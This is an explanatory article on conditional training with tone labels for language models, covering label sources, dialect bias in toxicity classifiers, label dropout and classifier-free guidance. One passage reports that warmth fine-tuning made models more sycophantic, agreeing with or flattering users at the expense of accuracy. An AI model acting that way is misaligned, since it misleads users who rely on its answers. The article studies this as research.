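# Tone Labels and Conditional Training: Teaching a Language Model Every Tone Instead of Rewarding One

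## What tone labels are and what they replace

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. The models learn from the writing of millions of people, which can be courteous, furious or, often, dull. Tone labels are one way to control that variety without discarding it. Developers label each passage of the training text with the name of its tone. After training, they put the same label in front of a request to get a reply in that tone.

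For example, a user might write that they have sent their landlord the wrong amount of rent and ask what to do. The reply depends on the label before the message.

| Label | Reply |
|---|---|
| warm | That's an easy slip to make, and you can put it right today. Tell your landlord what happened, then send the missing amount or ask for the extra back. |
| blunt | Tell your landlord today. If you paid too little, send the rest. If you paid too much, ask for the difference. |
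| playful | Your rent has gone on an adventure. Drop your landlord a note today, then send the missing coins after it or call the extra ones home. |

*Tone* is the emotional manner of a text, as distinct from its content. Some writers call it emotional register. The words in the left-hand column are *tone labels*. A label can also be a score, such as a politeness rating out of ten.

### How a model comes by its tone

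Models work in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In next-token training, the model takes the opening of a real passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable in that context. After enough of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text in the manner it began, so if a passage opens with an insult, the model will probably continue with another.

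Pretraining is the first and usually the longest round of training, on a huge mixed collection of web pages, books and code. It produces a model that continues text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers turn such models into assistants, Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a treaty on plant varieties. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection, such as questions with good answers. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through fine-tuning and further training with rewards, completes the same prompt with two tidy sentences about Bush's terms in office.

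The rewards come from a *reward model*, which developers train to score replies, using many examples of raters choosing the better of two replies to the same message. In *reward optimisation*, the language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring replies more probable. The score only approximates what people want, and training can over-optimise for it, so developers usually add a *KL penalty* (with strength β) that keeps the model close to its starting point. Lambert credits this stage with the "reliable, warm, and engaging answers" that users now expect, so raters' choices account for much of the friendliness of today's chatbots.

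Labels need no such stage. *Conditional training* is ordinary next-token training on text that carries its labels, usually in the form of *control tokens*, special tokens that stand before or within the text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain what the label adds with a simplified corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model without labels has to work out from the text so far which source it is in. The same reasoning holds for tones, and in symbols it reads:

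p(next token | text so far) = Σ p(next token | text so far, tone) × p(tone | text so far)

The sum runs over all the tones in the corpus. Suppose that after "Your essay" the word "sparkles" has a probability of 4% in warm text and zero in blunt text. If the text so far makes warm and blunt each 50% likely, the unlabelled model gives "sparkles" a probability of 2%. If the user then writes a few curt sentences that make blunt 90% likely and warm 10%, the probability drops to 0.4%. Whoever writes the context therefore sets the tone, even unintentionally. Ideally, a warm label removes the second factor from the formula and the probability stays at 4%, but in practice the text so far can still shift the tone away from the label.

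### Where tone shades into content

The three replies about the rent give the same instructions, but the warm one also claims that the slip is easy to make and that the user can fix it today. Either claim could be false. Lambert illustrates style with two replies to a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day, and these differ mostly in manner but also in some of their advice. The blunt reply opens with a prediction, "You'll be fine", and recommends going through the slides a few times. The warmer one calls the stress a normal reaction and recommends a single quick run.

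This matters most when someone wants reassurance. Askell and Carlsmith give an example in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its Claude models should behave. A person whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Saying that nothing could have helped would be kind but untrue. They suggest pointing out that hindsight makes things clear that weren't clear to the owner at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the owner cared. On this view, a gentle tone can change an answer's emphasis and framing but not its facts.

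Praise and hedging raise the same difficulty, less dramatically. "This is a strong draft" is encouraging, but it is also an assessment that may lead the writer to send the draft off. Askell and Carlsmith rule out such praise when it is false, even as a white lie. "This might possibly be infected" is softer than "this is infected", but it also reports less confidence. A label such as "tentative" or "assured" would therefore change both how the sentence sounds and what a reader learns about a wound.

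*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI's account of its published rules for model behaviour, draws a practical boundary between tone and factual stance. The rules include defaults, which describe what the model does when nobody has specified a preference. A *default tone* is therefore the tone a model uses when no label or instruction specifies another. OpenAI lets tone shift as a conversation develops, without anyone asking. The model may depart from truthfulness and objectivity only when explicitly instructed, so that a change of factual stance is always visible.

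Tone is easier to separate from content in written rules than in a trained model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the model's side of 1,617 real conversations in a warmer tone while keeping the content the same, and fine-tuned five models on the result. On questions with checkable answers, the models' error rate rose by 7.43 percentage points on average. The models also became more prone to *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Training on rewrites that changed only the tone had still changed the content of the models' answers. *Steerability* therefore has to include both how reliably the output changes as requested and whether it changes only in the respect requested. A label that makes replies warmer but also makes the model endorse mistakes fails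 the second requirement.

### Delete, reward or label

A developer might have an archive of a technical forum where many of the best answers are rude. The developer wants an assistant to learn from those answers but would rather it not be rude.

One option is *filtering*, which means scoring the text and removing whatever falls below a threshold before training starts. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which each document gets the average score of its sentences or lines, and the model makes several passes over the documents that remain. The model then writes politely because it has seen little else. But if the only correct fix for a printer fault was in a bad-tempered post, filtering removes the fix too. The model will probably also struggle to write a convincingly rude character in a short story, or to judge whether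 an email is hostile. Korbak and colleagues argue, citing earlier work, that removing all undesirable text badly damages a model's abilities, and that the loss of variety can make it less robust and more biased. They conclude that such text should stay in the training data in some form.

With reward optimisation, the model still pretrains on the whole archive, rude posts included, and training on raters' preferences then pushes it towards the tone they like. It can still give the printer fix, and it does so pleasantly without being prompted, which is what most users of a general assistant want most of the time. The method serves users who want another tone less well. The model can still produce other tones, and a user can ask for bluntness in plain words, but the training makes those tones less probable and doesn't train the model to produce them on request unless the raters' comparisons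 include such requests.

Labelling also keeps the whole archive, but marks each post as rude or civil. The model can then learn the fix from a rude post and associate the rudeness with the label. Given a polite label, it should produce the same fix politely. This depends on whether the model can use what it learned under one label when given another, which needs to be tested. If it can, the model can write in every tone it has seen, so it can also write for the novelist and the person with the hostile email.

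One drawback is that somebody has to make the labels. Another is that the model can now be rude on request, so somebody must decide who gets to set the label. A model trained only on labelled text may also do badly when the label is missing. The usual remedy is *label dropout*, in which developers leave the label off some training examples so that the model learns to work with or without one.

Rewarding and labelling can both start from the same scores. Korbak and colleagues use an automatic scorer to sort text segments into good and bad, then train on all of them, marking each with a control token for its class. The score is used to describe the text, whereas reward optimisation would train the model to raise it. A written instruction can also change tone after training, as can *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal activity while it writes. Both methods work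 with the range of tones that remains after training.

### From German pronouns to film reviews

An early use of the method controlled a narrow kind of politeness, the choice between the familiar German "you" (*du*) and the polite one (*Sie*). English has only "you", so a program translating from English has to guess which to use. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, added a special token to the end of the English sentence to show which form the German should use. They trained on 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles. Grammatical rules, applied automatically to the German side, labeled 0.48 million pairs as polite and 1.09 million as informal, and the rest counted as neutral.

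As a precaution, they included the mark on each labelled sentence only half the time, an early case of label dropout. They also gave neutral sentences a random mark equally often, so that the model would learn to ignore the mark where it was irrelevant and not add needless pronouns to match it.

The test used 2,000 sentences whose English contained "you" or a related form. When the researchers asked for polite output, 96% of the translations were polite or neutral, and when they asked for informal output, 98% were informal or neutral. They classified the translations with the same rules that had labelled the training text, so these figures measure grammatical form and give little evidence of whether a German reader would find the result courteous. With no tone label, the model defaulted to informal more often than human translators did, producing 1,471 informal translations against their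 1,047. This is probably because informal sentences outnumbered polite ones by more than two to one among the labelled training pairs, and a program that always looks for the most probable wording will use the majority form even more often than it appears in the training data.

The right label also improved translation. On BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, the system scored 20.7 without labels. It scored 23.9 when each sentence had the label that matched the human translation, and 17.9 when every sentence had the polite label. The label didn't always determine the tone. "You foolish boy" was translated in the familiar form even with the polite label, because people rarely say such a thing politely.

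In *Controlling Linguistic Style Aspects in Neural Language Generation*, Ficler and Goldberg (2017) extended labelling from one property to six, and from translation to free writing. They split about a million film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes into 2.77 million sentences and labelled each for four aspects of style: length, professional or colloquial manner, personal or impersonal voice, and heavy or light use of adjectives. Two further labels covered content: the aspect of the film under discussion and the reviewer's sentiment. Sentiment belongs with content because whether the reviewer liked the film is the main thing a review reports.

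Their most telling experiment tested a combination of labels that was missing from the training data. They removed all 75,421 sentences that discussed the plot in a personal voice, retrained the model, and asked it to write such sentences. Every sentence it produced contained "I" or "my", their test for a personal voice, and 82.4% were about the plot, compared with 97.8% for a model trained on the full data. So the model had learned the two labels separately enough to combine them, though less reliably. This modestly supports the hope that a model can learn a printer fix from a rude post and give it in a polite reply. The model had more trouble with aspects of manner that can't be measured by counting words. Human judges who saw one sentence written under the "professional" label and one written under its opposite identified the professional one in 72.1% of pairs, where guessing would give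 50%.

Ficler and Goldberg also trained a separate model only on sentences with the wanted properties, which amounts to deleting everything else. In two of the four sets of properties they tested, the separate model predicted matching sentences better than the labelled model when it had to match at most two or three properties. With each further property, the separate model had less training text, and the labelled model, which trained on all the sentences, came to predict better. Deletion may therefore be good enough for a developer who wants a single common tone and has plenty of text in it.

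Later work used a wider range of labels and larger models. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters with codes for the source and kind of each text. Castillo and colleagues have since trained a model of about three billion parameters with 844 labels, each of which can be switched on or off for the next stretch of text.

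## How training text gets its tone labels

German grammar marks politeness, so Sennrich and colleagues could use rules to label film subtitles. Few other tones have such a convenient marker, and a pretraining collection is too large for anyone to read. Developers therefore take their labels from website records, volunteers, word counts and other models. Whatever the source, the model learns what the label tracks, which can differ a lot from what its name suggests.

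### Labels that arrive with the text

Web text usually comes with metadata, such as its web address, its forum or a star rating. Keskar and colleagues took CTRL's control codes from this metadata. They cut 140 GB of text into sequences of a few hundred tokens and started each one with its code, such as Books, Reviews or Horror. After training, they could change how the model continued the same opening words by changing the code. Given "A knife", the model wrote about screams and a weeping spider with the Horror code, while with the Reviews code it continued "is a tool and this one does the job well."

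Another code gave the star rating of a review. "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, and "Rating: 1.0" produced a complaint about a flimsy case. Amazon's customers had in effect labelled the sentiment at no cost to the researchers. But stars measure satisfaction, not tone, and a dissatisfied customer can write courteously. A model trained on these labels will complain when given the one-star label, in whatever mix of tones one-star reviewers use.

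Metadata labels also affect much of the content. Keskar and colleagues also used web addresses as codes, including an invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister. Changing only the year in the address changed the leaders in the article from Bush and Blair (2007) to Obama and Cameron (2014) to Trump and May (2018). The Horror code likewise produces knives and spiders as well as dread. A developer who wants only the dread needs a label that covers dread on many topics.

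A model trained this way can also guess the label of new text, using Bayes' rule:

p(code | text) ∝ p(text | code) × p(code)

The most likely code is the one that makes the text most probable, after weighting each code by how common it is. Keskar and colleagues weighted all codes equally because using their actual proportions favoured the largest sources too heavily. Small changes to the text could change the guess. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top guess from a forum for unpopular opinions to a forum for simple explanations.

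### Ratings by volunteers

People can judge tone directly. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes 161,443 messages collected for training chatbots. More than 13,500 volunteers wrote nearly all of them, playing both the user and the assistant, and gave 461,292 ratings. The five-point scales ran from serious to humorous, ordinary to creative, rude to polite, and violent to harmless, with another for overall quality. Toxicity had no separate scale, but raters answered yes-or-no questions about hate speech, sexual content and inappropriate messages. The guidelines listed signs of each tone, such as wordplay and sarcasm for humour, or "please" and insults for politeness. The project aimed for three reviews of each reply. Scores like these can serve as labels with little further work, as Nvidia's HelpSteer ratings later did.

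Kilcher and colleagues give no figure for how closely the raters agreed with one another. They compare the yes-or-no answers with scores from Detoxify, an automatic toxicity classifier, on 115,153 messages. The two correlate, but that doesn't show whether two people would give a joke the same score.

Other datasets give a rough idea of how well raters agree. In *Just Say No* (2021), a study of how chatbots respond to offensive remarks, pairs of raters agreed 82.8% of the time on whether a message was offensive. Most messages were inoffensive, so raters would often have agreed by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.42, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement. *Empathic Conversations* (2022) reports an alpha of 0.49 for labels on single turns of a conversation.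 In *ConvoDrift* (2026), three raters judged whether the tone of a conversation changed and in which direction, and agreement was much higher, at 0.76 and 0.78. A change over several turns is probably easier to recognise than the tone of one message, so agreement on OpenAssistant's single-message ratings may be closer to the lower figures.

Combining several ratings helps. *Just Say No* counted a message as offensive if at least two of five raters thought so, and the combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator on 40 conversations. But combining ratings can't remove a bias most raters share. In a survey of OpenAssistant's contributors, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. If most of them see a certain kind of banter as friendly, a third review won't reveal that other people find it hostile.

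The guidelines also told volunteers to be polite and friendly when writing as the assistant, even to rude users. This suits a dataset of good replies, but it leaves few rude ones from which a model could learn the low end of the politeness scale.

### Properties that software can count

Some properties of text can be labeled without a judge. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) describes building a small chatbot that made small talk in the character of an invented person, and trying to control four properties of its replies. None is exactly a tone, but they affect whether a chatbot comes across as curious, dull or inattentive.

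| Property | How the software measured it | Result of training with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Question-asking | Whether the reply contained a question mark | Questions in 1.4% to 97.7% of replies, depending on the label |
| Specificity | Average rarity of the words in the reply | Worked, over a fairly narrow range |
| Relatedness | Similarity in meaning between the reply and the other person's last message | Barely learned |
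| Repetition | Overlap between the reply and the chatbot's earlier ones | Failed |

The method needs a limited set of labels, but rarity and similarity are continuous scores, so the researchers divided the scores into ranges. For specificity, they used ten ranges of equal size, each with its own label. Questions had eleven labels, from 0 to 10, each standing for the share of replies that contained a question. The researchers assigned training examples to these labels at random so that 30% of the replies with label 3 contained a question, 40% of those with label 4, and so on. They could then set one label for a whole conversation without specifying which replies should contain a question.

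The two failures had different causes. The chatbot often repeated itself, but its training text contained little repetition. In the human conversations, 4.65% of word pairs had already appeared in the same speaker's earlier messages, compared with 46.85% for the chatbot in its usual setting. With so few repetitive examples, the model couldn't learn what the label meant. Conditional training can only teach a contrast that the text contains, so the same limit would apply to a rudeness label on OpenAssistant's polite replies.

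The model learned properties of the reply alone much more easily than relatedness, which depends on both the reply and the message it answers. This could matter for tones such as tactful or consoling, which also depend on what the other person has just said. But the chatbot was a small network of a kind that developers have since largely replaced, so the result is weak evidence about today's models.

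For these two properties, the researchers used weighted decoding, which raises or lowers the probability of certain words while the model writes. It needs no labelled examples and can force almost any property of individual words, but strong settings produced nonsense. In one example, the reply to a law student at the highest specificity setting began "Oh wow! Merna jean isa paino". The model trained with labels gave only sensible replies in the same example, though they varied less in specificity.

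See and colleagues then had more than 100 people chat with each of 28 versions of the chatbot and rate the conversation. Eleven versions used trained labels, six for questions and five for specificity. The others were plain versions or used only weighted decoding. The eleven also used weighted decoding to suppress repetition. This discouraged word pairs that the chatbot had already used, including "do you" and "what is", so the share of questions at the top question setting fell from 97.7% to 79.7%. A version that relaxed this rule reached 99.5%. The table shows average ratings out of 4 for the six question settings.

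| Question label | Replies with a question | Engaging | Good listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.92 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 17.3% | 2.94 | 3.32 |
| 4 | 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.37 |
| 7 | 65.7% | 3.07 | 3.23 |
| 10 | 79.7% | 2.90 | 3.12 |
| 10, relaxed rule | 99.5% | 2.84 | 3.18 |

The chatbot rated most engaging asked a question in 65.7% of its replies, and the one rated the best listener did so in 48.9%. People in the original conversations asked one in only 28.8% of theirs. The best rate therefore depended on which quality the developer wanted, and matching the human average would have maximized neither. The exact best rates are uncertain because individual ratings varied widely. Label 7's 0.19-point lead over label 4 in engagingness is only about one and a half times its standard error. The task also told people to get to know each other, which probably made them more tolerant of questions than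 they would be elsewhere.

A developer who raised the specificity label to make a chatbot less dull would also have made it ask fewer questions. The share of replies with a question fell from 48.8% at the lowest tested setting to 8.5% at the highest, probably because the label was for rare words and common questions consist mostly of common ones.

### How a classifier's mistakes reach the model

Friendliness can't be measured with a simple count, so the usual method is to have people label a sample of passages, train a classifier on them, and use it to label the rest. Some classifiers distinguish more than two hundred styles, and others use a model's internal activity instead of the text. All of them make mistakes, which do the most damage when the tone is rare.

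Suppose that 10% of a collection is friendly. A classifier catches 80% of the friendly passages and mislabels 10% of the others. In a thousand passages, this gives:

| | Labelled friendly | Not labelled friendly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not friendly | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 passages labelled friendly are friendly, so a model that learns the label perfectly will write something friendly 47% of the time when given that label. This is much better than the 10% it would manage without a label, but a user who asked for friendliness would still be disappointed more often than not. More training won't help, because the model's output already matches the labelled passages.

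The usual test scores can hide the problem. This classifier labels 890 of the 1,000 passages correctly, an accuracy of 89%. On a test set with equal numbers of friendly and unfriendly passages, 89% of the passages it labelled friendly would be friendly. In the collection, only 47% are, because unfriendly passages outnumber friendly ones nine to one, so even a small error rate produces many false labels.

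A stricter threshold is often worthwhile, even though it misses more friendly passages. If it catches half of 100 friendly passages and mislabels 1% of 900 others, the friendly label goes to 50 friendly passages and 9 others, so 85% of the labels are correct. The developer can leave doubtful passages unlabelled and still train on them, as with label dropout. A developer who instead used this threshold to filter for friendly text would lose half of it.

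### Labelling by language model

Developers can now also get labels by giving a language model written instructions, which can be very short. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification* (2024) tells the model to answer 1 if a reply is toxic and 0 if it isn't, without explanation. *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026) instead asks the model to explain why a joke succeeded or failed with its audience, without assuming that the dataset is correct or forcing an explanation on weak evidence. The model can also report missing context, a possible transcription error, or a joke that may have depended on something outside the text. A developer can use these warnings to withhold a label where the text doesn't support one.

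Machine labels agree with people's labels about as well as people often agree with one another. *Deceptive Humor* (2025) compared machine and human labels for humorous comments based on false claims. For the English comments, kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.63 for the type of humour and 0.45 for the level of satire. Human raters in the other datasets did different tasks, so the comparison is loose. A language model can label far more text than volunteers can, but if one model labels everything, it can repeat the same misjudgement throughout the collection.

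### When a rudeness label tracks dialect

The classifier's mistakes in the friendliness example could have been random, but mistakes that follow a pattern are worse because the model learns the pattern as part of the tone. The best-documented case involves African American English, which has its own consistent grammar and more than 30 million speakers.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensive or abusive language. In one, the "offensive" label correlated at 0.42 with the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels and tested it on tweets that raters had not labelled offensive. It marked 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in white-aligned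 English, the variety they associated with white users. Perspective, a public toxicity scorer, scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although speakers of the dialect don't consider the second phrase toxic.

Some of the bias arose because raters didn't know a tweet's dialect. Sap and colleagues had new raters judge 1,351 tweets, and told some of them the likely dialect of each tweet. The share of answers saying that a tweet in African American English could offend someone was 42.5% without this information and 33.1% with it. Later work, cited in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026), found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found bias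 in the same direction in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

A model trained on such labels could learn that "polite" partly means "in Standard English". Someone who asked for a polite answer in African American English might then get an answer in another dialect, or a worse answer. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found this kind of damage when they used toxicity labels to make GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. They tried four methods, including further training on non-toxic text and choosing the least toxic of ten replies. Human judges found that the quality of GPT-2's writing fell more when the opening was in African American English than when it was in white-aligned English.

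Stronger detoxification increased the gap, which Xu and colleagues measured with perplexity. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts real text less well. The original model's perplexity was about three times as high on inoffensive tweets in African American English as on their white-aligned equivalents. At the strongest setting of one method, it was almost 400 times as high. None of the four methods was conditional training on the full range of text, but Xu and colleagues expected models such as CTRL to have the same bias and sentiment labels to cause similar problems. Both are predictions, though the mechanism Xu and colleagues describe requires only biased labels.

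Filtering and reward optimisation also have this problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that quality and toxicity filters remove a disproportionate amount of African American English from pretraining text. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences less well for text in the dialect, by 4% on average, and often gave it lower scores. Labelling at least keeps the text in the collection, so a developer who discovers the mistake can correct the labels and retrain.

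Newer tools still show the bias. In *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, Resende, Nery and colleagues (2024) tested scorers including Perspective, Detoxify and three common sentiment tools, and found the bias in most of them. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) ran a widely used toxicity classifier on 10,000 tweets in each dialect and got average scores of 0.279 for African American English and 0.148 for Standard English. The tweets weren't matched for content, so some of that gap could come from differences in topic.

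*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) addresses that objection by comparing tweets in African American English with Standard English translations of them. Six open-weight language models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, labelled each version as positive, negative or neutral. The two labels differed for 15% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model. This counts differences in either direction, so it doesn't show how often the dialect received the harsher label. Translation can also change a tweet's sentiment, so the researchers translated the tweets back into African American English and kept only those whose label was the same after both translations and whose new wording native speakers found natural. For Gemma 3, one of the steadier models, the labels still differed for 13% of these pairs.

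More capable classifiers may still have such gaps. Sabadin and colleagues tested whether five open moderation systems could tell hateful messages from similar-looking harmless ones in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. Although the test covered hate rather than tone, a rudeness classifier has to make much the same distinction between how a message looks and what the writer is doing with it. Before training on the classifier's labels, a developer can run it on matched pairs like the translated tweets and see whether the label changes with the dialect.

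## How a model learns to write in the tone a label names

Once the passages have labels, the training procedure stays almost the same. The label becomes one more token in the context, and the model learns how text tends to continue after it.

### One labelled example in training

For the warm reply to the tenant who sent the wrong amount of rent, the training example consists of the tenant's message, a control token for "warm", and the reply. The control token is new to the model, so it gets its own *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model. *Style Control for Schema-Guided Natural Language Generation* (Tsai, Oraby and colleagues, 2021) added labels to GPT-2 in this way for the short messages of a booking assistant. At first, the numbers in a new embedding carry no information about tone.

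Training then reduces the same loss as for unlabelled text:

loss = −Σ log p(next token | message, label, reply so far)

The sum runs over the tokens of the reply. When training makes "slip" more probable after "That's an easy", it also adjusts the numbers in the "warm" embedding, because that embedding contributed to the prediction. After thousands of warm replies on different topics, the embedding's values make warm wording more probable on most of those topics.

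Developers often don't train the model to predict the label itself. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each web page's address before its text and found in early trials that training the model to predict the address slightly reduced its later performance. When they replaced each address with a random string, the model's average score on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 56.7%, so for that purpose the labels only needed to mark which pages belonged together. Labels in ordinary words have the further advantage that the model can interpret ones it has never seen. When the researchers put invented addresses such as www.factquizmaster.com before the test questions, the score rose slightly, to 57.2%.

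### What the label adds, and what happens without it

The trained model approximates p(reply | context, label). Bayes' rule shows how this differs from what an unlabelled model learns. The probability that a reply and a label occur together can be written in two ways:

p(reply, label | context) = p(reply | context, label) × p(label | context)

p(reply, label | context) = p(reply | context) × p(label | context, reply)

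The right-hand sides must be equal. Dividing both by p(label | context), which is the same for every possible reply, gives:

p(reply | context, label) ∝ p(reply | context) × p(label | context, reply)

The first factor is how common the reply is in this context, whatever its label. The second is how likely the labeller is to give it the label. Suppose 30% of answers to the tenant are a certain blunt reply and 10% are a certain warm one. Suppose also that the labeller marks the blunt reply as warm 5% of the time and the warm reply 90% of the time. The products are 1.5% and 9%, so the warm reply goes from a third as likely as the blunt one without the label to six times as likely with the warm label.

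The formula also shows when a label will change a reply's content. If the labeller responds only to tone, two equally warm replies keep their relative probabilities, even if one is correct and the other is wrong. But if the labeller is more likely to mark a reply as warm when it contains good news, the trained model's warm replies will contain more good news.

Without a label, the model's prediction is a weighted sum over all the tones, and the weights, p(tone | context), determine its default tone. If 60% of replies to similar messages in the training text are warm and 40% are blunt, the model will write a warm reply about 60% of the time and a blunt one about 40% of the time. It won't usually write something lukewarm, because its own first words become part of the context. If "Oh no" opens 20% of warm replies and 1% of blunt ones, the weight on warm rises from 60% to 97% once the model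 has written it. A model has a default tone even if nobody chose one, because the weights come from the proportions of tones in the training text until later training changes them.

### Where to put labels and when to leave them off

A label can cover a whole document, one turn of a conversation or a single sentence. CTRL used one code for each sequence of a few hundred tokens. This requires few labels, but a complaint that starts politely and ends angrily gets only one. Sentence labels, such as the good and bad tokens that Korbak and colleagues used, are more precise, though a sentence gives a classifier less evidence. For a chatbot, the turn is a natural unit because the user may want a different tone in the next reply. Labels can also be graded, for example by degree of politeness, if each grade has enough examples.

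Label dropout determines how well the model works without a label. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens for each arrangement, then tested each model without labels.

| Web addresses in training | Average score without an address |
|---|---|
| Never | 55.7% |
| Always | 50.3% |
| On 90% of the text, mixed throughout | 56.4% |
| On the first 90% of training, then never | 56.7% |

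A small share of unlabelled text was therefore enough to remove the damage. The model still responded to labels after the final unlabelled stage. The text it generated after Wikipedia's address was less toxic than the text it generated with no address.

The kind of document may be harder to infer from a short message. The tests in the table put five worked examples before each question, so the model had plenty of text to infer it from. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated artificial sentences from 32 grammars, each defined by five two-way choices, and trained small models with labels for none, three or all five of the choices. Half of the examples in the labelled versions had no labels. The models then had to finish sentences grammatically from unlabelled openings of different lengths.

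| Choices labelled in training | 5-token opening | 10 tokens | 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| All five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

Higuchi and colleagues attribute the failures to the weights in the sum over labels. A model that is often given the label gets less practice inferring it, and a short opening contains few clues. A chatbot trained with tone labels could similarly be erratic when a user just writes "hi", though the analogy is loose because the experiments used artificial grammars. All the models also predicted the next token about equally well at every position tested, including the fifth, which is hard to reconcile with such a collapse in finished sentences.

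### Strengthening a label while the model writes

A model that works both with and without a label makes it possible to exaggerate the label's effect. The technique, *classifier-free guidance*, comes from image generation. Sanchez, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance*, adapted it to language models. At each step, the software runs the model twice, with the label and without it, and combines the results:

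log p_γ(token) = log p(token) + γ × [log p(token | label) − log p(token)]

All the probabilities depend on the text so far, and the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The strength, γ, is 0 for the unlabelled model and 1 for the ordinary labelled one. Values above 1 amplify the label's effect. If "sparkles" has a probability of 4% with a warm label and 2% without, a strength of 3 gives it 4% × (4/2)² = 16% before rescaling. At the same strength, a word with a probability of 2% with the label and 4% without falls to 0.5%. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly a token suggests the label, so the model itself acts as the classifier.

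Sanchez and colleagues tested this on GPT4All, a small chatbot, with written instructions such as one to give a sad response. They contrasted each instruction with the chatbot's default one. Volunteers compared guided and ordinary replies without knowing which was which. At a guidance strength of 3, they thought the guided reply followed the instruction better 75% of the time, and both replies were about equally relevant to the user's question. Relevance fell at strengths of 4 and above.

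Stronger guidance can also change what a reply claims. When asked to explain the Cambridge Analytica scandal enthusiastically, the ordinary chatbot gave a flat summary. At a strength of 5, the reply opened with "Oh my goodness! What a scandal!" and added that the company was "essentially hacking people's brains". In a test on programming problems, the smallest model solved 11.0% on the first attempt without guidance, 11.8% at a strength of 1.1, and 8.6% at a strength of 2. Guidance roughly doubles the computation.

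### A chatbot with 217 styles

*Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, by Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020), is the fullest early test of tone labels in conversation. Its 217 styles include both tones, such as Sympathetic and Angry, and character traits, such as Scholarly and Cowardly. The styles came from a collection of short conversations about pictures, in which each person wrote in a randomly assigned style. A chatbot trained directly on these conversations sometimes referred to pictures that weren't there, so the researchers used the conversations only to train a classifier, which then labelled the style of four collections of ordinary conversation.

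The classifier identified the assigned style 13.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Many styles are near-synonyms, such as Sympathetic, Empathetic and Compassionate, and some people had probably written messages that showed little of their assigned style. The labels it gave most often to the ordinary conversations were sensible. In a collection where people discussed Wikipedia articles, it labeled 27.6% of messages Knowledgeable or Scholarly, and its most common label for people listening to someone's emotional story was Sympathetic.

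Smith and colleagues then fine-tuned three copies of a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot, one with labels on none of the examples, one with labels on 75% and one with labels on all of them. They measured how often the classifier found the requested style in the replies, and the perplexity of a separate, smaller chatbot on those replies. People also talked with some versions, tried to pick the chatbot's style from five options, and rated how human it seemed on a scale of 1 to 5.

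| Labels in training | Label in use | Classifier finds style | Perplexity | People pick style | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Yes | 27.8% | 4.26 | 41.3% | 3.86 |
| 75% | Yes | 23.2% | 4.17 | 34.9% | 3.77 |
| 100% | No | 1.3% | 4.03 | not tested | not tested |
| 75% | No | 1.3% | 3.76 | 18.2% | 4.10 |
| 0% | No | 1.4% | 3.63 | 14.2% | 4.06 |

The researchers obtained the classifier's figures by requesting each style as often as it occurred in training. When they requested every style equally often, the figures for the two labelled versions fell to 14.0% and 11.7%, so the labels gave less control over the rarer styles. Label dropout reduced control somewhat but made the unlabelled replies more like those of the chatbot that had never seen a label.

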